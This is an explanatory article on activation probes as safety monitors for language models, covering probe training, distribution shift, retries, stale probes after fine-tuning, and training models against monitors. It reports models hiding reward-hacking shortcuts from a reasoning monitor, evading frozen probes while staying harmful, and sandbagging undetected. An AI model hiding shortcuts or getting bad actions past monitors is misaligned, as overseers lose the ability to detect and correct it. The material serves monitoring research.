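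A monitor's inputs in use can differ from its training data for four reasons:

- The recorded texts are unlike the live ones, often because a person or another model wrote them.
- Alarms change what the watched system does next.
- Developers use the alarms to train the watched system.
- Developers update the watched system for some other reason.

### How to train a linear probe

A linear probe is a single weighted sum of a model's activations. Training it takes four steps:

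1. Collect texts and label each one, with $y=1$ for harmful and $y=0$ for harmless.
2. Run the frozen language model over each text and save its activations $x$ at one layer, either at the last token or averaged over all tokens.
3. Fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise the average of
$$-\,y\log\sigma(w\cdot x+b)-(1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\big).$$
4. Use separate texts to choose a threshold, and raise an alarm whenever $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ exceeds it.

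The language model's weights never change. At a layer with 4,096 numbers per token, the probe has only 4,097 parameters, so a thousand labelled texts can be enough to train it.

Researchers usually report a probe's *AUC*, the probability that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a live monitor needs one to decide which scores to flag. Because almost all live traffic is harmless, Kramár and colleagues gave the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks when they chose their threshold.

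### Texts that the watched model did not write

Natural examples of rare, serious behaviour are scarce. The forum post *Testing few shot coup probes* points out that developers who had many recordings of a model planning to escape would probably stop using that model. It suggests forcing a model to output something malicious and recording its activations. These data are off-policy, and the activations may look different when the model produces such an output unforced. According to *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, early work on probes for falsehood had a similar weakness because researchers generally tested the probes on human-written text.

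Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, compared linear probes for lies trained on prewritten answers with probes trained on the monitored model's own answers. Both sets paired a truthful and a deceptive answer to each question, and the prewritten ones came from people or other models. In a model with 8 billion parameters, with the threshold set to catch most lies, a probe trained on the prewritten answers flagged more than half of the model's own truthful answers. Training the probe on the model's own answers reduced these false positives.

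The cause is less clear. The ready-made answers were terse, so the probe may have reacted to the model's style instead of to any difference between writing a lie and reading one. Probes did well when both training and use involved ready-made answers, so a match between training and use seems to matter more than who wrote the text.

Changing the subject between training and testing had a similarly bad effect. With the threshold set to catch 90% of lies, probes tested on the dataset they were trained on flagged 0.3% of honest answers from a Llama model and 1.9% from a Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and between 43% and 67% for Qwen.

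Hollinsworth and colleagues used prompts that asked for deception, so even the on-policy lies in this experiment were not spontaneous. A probe can learn to detect such a prompt instead of the lie. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing text that gave the behaviour away lowered AUC by 8 to 38 points. On models trained to underperform deliberately without mentioning it, probes had an AUC of 0.51, barely above guessing, compared with 0.89 in an ordinary test.

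On-policy data alone don't solve the problem. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, put open models under pressure in 12 settings and collected cases where the models contradicted what they had said in a neutral context. They then trained Gemma 3 models to read a transcript and say whether it contained a lie. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training set but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, and more varied training data didn't help. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, scored 0.98 to 0.99 with a simple prompt and no training. Noisy labels may explain part of the failure, since a review by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them.

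*Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on* reports a counterexample from a related task. A language model trained to confess to wrong answers generalised better when it practised on answers it would never have given than when it practised on its own mistakes. But the model was learning to report on itself, which is a different skill from reading a model's activations.

### Long prompts

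Google's probes read prompts written by users, not text from the watched model, so the concern is that live prompts can be much longer than training prompts. The table shows how five of Kramár and colleagues' probes performed on these longer prompts.

| Probe | Attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
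| Attention, short training prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, long prompts added to training | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention within short windows, short training prompts | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The two linear probes have the same form and training, and differ only in how they combine token scores. Suppose harmful tokens score 5 and ordinary ones −1. With 100 of each, the average is 2. If the same 100 harmful tokens sit in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999. The probe had therefore learned to recognise an attack, but averaging diluted the signal. Taking the highest moving average instead restored the signal but caused many more false alarms.

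Training on long prompts worked well but cost 22 times as much. The last probe in the table, which finds the highest-scoring window of ten tokens, did almost as well without any long prompts in its training data. A developer who knows in advance what will change therefore has alternatives to collecting data from live use when dealing with a shift.

### What an alarm leaves behind

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are bad, and a monitor flags 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones. The serving software blocks whatever the monitor flags. Out of 10,000 outputs:

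| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 |
| Good | 99 | 9,801 |

About 0.1% of the outputs that pass are bad, a tenth of the original rate. If the developer retrains the monitor on its own decisions, the ten bad outputs it missed enter the training set labeled harmless, and the 99 false alarms enter it labeled harmful. The new monitor would then learn to treat its predecessor's misses as harmless. The old monitor would also get a perfect score on any test that used these labels.

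People who check the alarms can correct the 99 false alarms but not the ten missed cases. *Testing few shot coup probes* proposes adding the activations from caught escape attempts to the training set. This should help if all such attempts look alike, but it has the same limit, because the new examples come only from kinds of attempt the probe can already detect.

To find the misses, someone has to review outputs that passed. A reviewer who picked them at random would need to read about 2,900 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one bad output. A second monitor with the same error rates could greatly reduce the number of reviews. It would flag nine of the ten misses and 98 good outputs, so a reviewer would find nine bad outputs in 107 reviews. This assumes that the two monitors err independently, which is probably false for two probes trained on the same recordings.

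Retries also give an agent more chances to get a bad action past the monitor. If every attempt at a task is bad and the monitor has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% after three attempts and 88% after twenty. Real attempts at the same task resemble each other, so the monitor may catch them all or miss them all. Explaining a refusal may also lead the agent to a harmless approach. But if the agent keeps making bad attempts, limiting retries does as much for safety as improving the detection rate.

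In *steering*, the software responds to an alarm by shifting the model's activations. If it shifts them along the probe's direction, replacing $x$ with $x-\alpha w/\|w\|^2$, the probe's score before the logistic function falls by exactly $\alpha$ regardless of what the model writes next, so a low score at that layer is no evidence of good behaviour. Later layers then receive activations that were absent from the training data, so probes there are also subject to covariate shift.

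### Updates that leave a probe stale

A probe depends on how one version of a model arranges its activations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters, froze the probes, and tested them again after routine updates to the models. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, private information and high-stakes situations, and to distinguish unsafe requests from similar safe ones. Duan made 2,520 comparisons across layers, random seeds and updates, using the same prompts before and after each update.

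Quantization lowered AUC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's weights, caused losses that large in 43% of probes, and LoRA training on a quantized model caused them in 54%. About one probe in seven fell below an AUC of 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable monitor. It makes sense that fine-tuning did more damage, because it is meant to change the computations that quantization is designed to preserve.

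AUC understates the practical loss. Probes for harmful requests lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC over all updates, but their detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases. Probes for unsafe requests that resemble safe ones had large drops in only 8% of cases, even though some of the updates trained the model's refusals directly, so changing a behaviour doesn't necessarily degrade its monitor.

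In most cases the information was still there. New probes trained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels:

1. Run the old and new models on the same unlabelled prompts, giving activations $x$ and $x'$.
2. Fit a map $A$ so that $Ax'$ is close to $x$.
3. Apply the old probe to $Ax'$.

Of the 216 cases tested, 111 needed repair, and this repaired all of them. Duan's criterion was lenient, counting a case as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUC, but the results exceeded it. Probes for private information returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

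Using identical prompts isolates the change in activations, but an updated model also writes different answers. In a small check of 12 cases, AUC fell by 0.082 for probes that read the model's responses and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts. A monitor of outputs may therefore need new text from the updated model as well as a new map. The developer also has to notice that a probe is stale before repairing it, and a stale probe's scores still look normal. Duan recommends retesting monitors after any fine-tuning.

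### Training the model on its monitor's alarms

All of these updates changed the activations without any pressure to evade the probe. If developers penalise a model for triggering the monitor, they create optimisation feedback, as with a reward model. The model can lower its penalty by behaving better or by behaving just as badly in a way the monitor doesn't detect.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an accidental experiment of this kind. It reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts (passing a task's checks without doing the task properly) was also acting on a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

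According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to the frequency of hacking-related terms. Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common over the same period. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The evidence comes from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

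If the 26% tracks the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts that the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The terms declined far more than the openly discussed shortcuts did, perhaps because the model used fewer of these words each time it discussed a shortcut. Anyone who counted only the terms would have concluded that the model had improved. A monitor that caught every shortcut mentioned in the reasoning would have detected 89% of all shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

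### The best case for training on monitors

The strongest evidence in favour comes from *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). The researchers fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, then trained two language models that readily complied with harmful requests. The models wrote their own answers, and the training penalised every token whose activations the probe scored as harmful. For a probe score $z$ that is positive for harmful tokens, the penalty was

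$$\max(0,\,1+z),$$

which is zero once the score is below −1. A second term limited changes to the model's answers to ordinary requests.

With a frozen probe, the penalty fell to zero while harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the model's activations across the probe's boundary without removing the harmful behaviour. When the researchers kept training the probe after each update to the model, harmfulness fell substantially and general ability changed little. The same method raised a 14-billion-parameter model's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them. The score measures how often a model under pressure avoids contradicting its stated beliefs.

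The researchers updated the probe by running the original 1,500 labelled answers through the latest version of the model and training on the resulting activations. This kept the probe current as the model's activations changed, but the probe was never trained on the model's own new answers. Its labels always came from the dataset, which also avoided the error of training the probe on its own decisions.

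The two selected models were less harmful, but explicit refusals made up at most 1% of their answers. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model treated "bomb" as a kind of dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A large share of the other answers was disrupted text, particularly from one of the two models. A probe specifies only what a model should avoid writing. In the honesty experiment, the answers remained coherent.

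New probes could still detect harmfulness and dishonesty after training, with AUCs of 0.85 to 0.90 and 0.98 to 0.99 respectively, close to the original values. This is evidence that training on a monitor doesn't always destroy the signal. However, the probes were tested on held-out answers from the same recorded datasets. A high AUC on those answers doesn't rule out the possibility that a model represents harm clearly in text others wrote, while probes miss the harmful answers it still produces itself.

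Developers can also use a monitor less directly, to decide who labels the training data. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran their lie detector only while they labelled comparisons for a reward model. Flagged answers went to a reliable but expensive labeller, and the rest went to a cheap one that lies could fool. The language model never trained on the detector's score, but with a detector that caught 99% of lies in the fine-tuning data, the rate of undetected lies after training was still 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend with size is encouraging, but both rates are far above the 1% of lies that the detector had missed. Training could favour the missed lies because they went to the labeller more likely to reward them.

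Filtering a fixed dataset once puts even less pressure on the monitor, because the model has no chance to adapt to the monitor over many rounds. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that began to comply with certain harmful requests during preference training. Removing the examples that a probe flagged and retraining the model reduced this behaviour by 63%.

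Training a model to be easier to monitor can backfire too. In *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, a model learned to make its deception more visible to a probe. The probe got better at detecting deception in new examples of the kind of role-play used in training, but worse at detecting deception that the researcher elicited in other ways.

### Why keep some monitors out

The argument for a held-out monitor is that alarm counts become ambiguous once a model is trained to reduce them. Suppose a model produces 100 bad outputs and a monitor flags 90. After the model is trained against it, the monitor flags nine. Either the model now produces ten bad outputs and the monitor still catches 90% of them, or the model still produces 100 and the monitor catches only 9%. A second monitor that catches 80% of bad outputs and was not used in training would flag about eight in the first case and 80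 in the second.

A held-out monitor is useful only if training has not damaged it as well. A model that learns to hide shortcuts from one monitor of its reasoning also hides them from any other, so a held-out copy of the same monitor would have been little use in Google's run. Google detected the change because it also examined the solutions. A held-out monitor should therefore check something different from the training monitor, such as finished code instead of reasoning. A held-out probe also needs regular realignment or retraining, because fine-tuning can make it out of date even when the model isn't trained against it.

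If developers hold a monitor out of training, they can't use what it detects to improve the model directly. Google still does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run to explain why. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* argues against a blanket ban on training with interpretability tools, a practice that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz had called "the most forbidden technique". The two positions are compatible if developers train on some monitors and hold out others.

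Even if no model trains on a held-out monitor's score, developers still use the monitor to select models, so its approval becomes less reliable with repeated use, as with the sealed judge of the driving policies. Suppose the monitor wrongly clears one bad model in twenty, and the developer responds to each failure by training another version until one passes. If every version is bad and the monitor's errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that it will clear one within twenty attempts.
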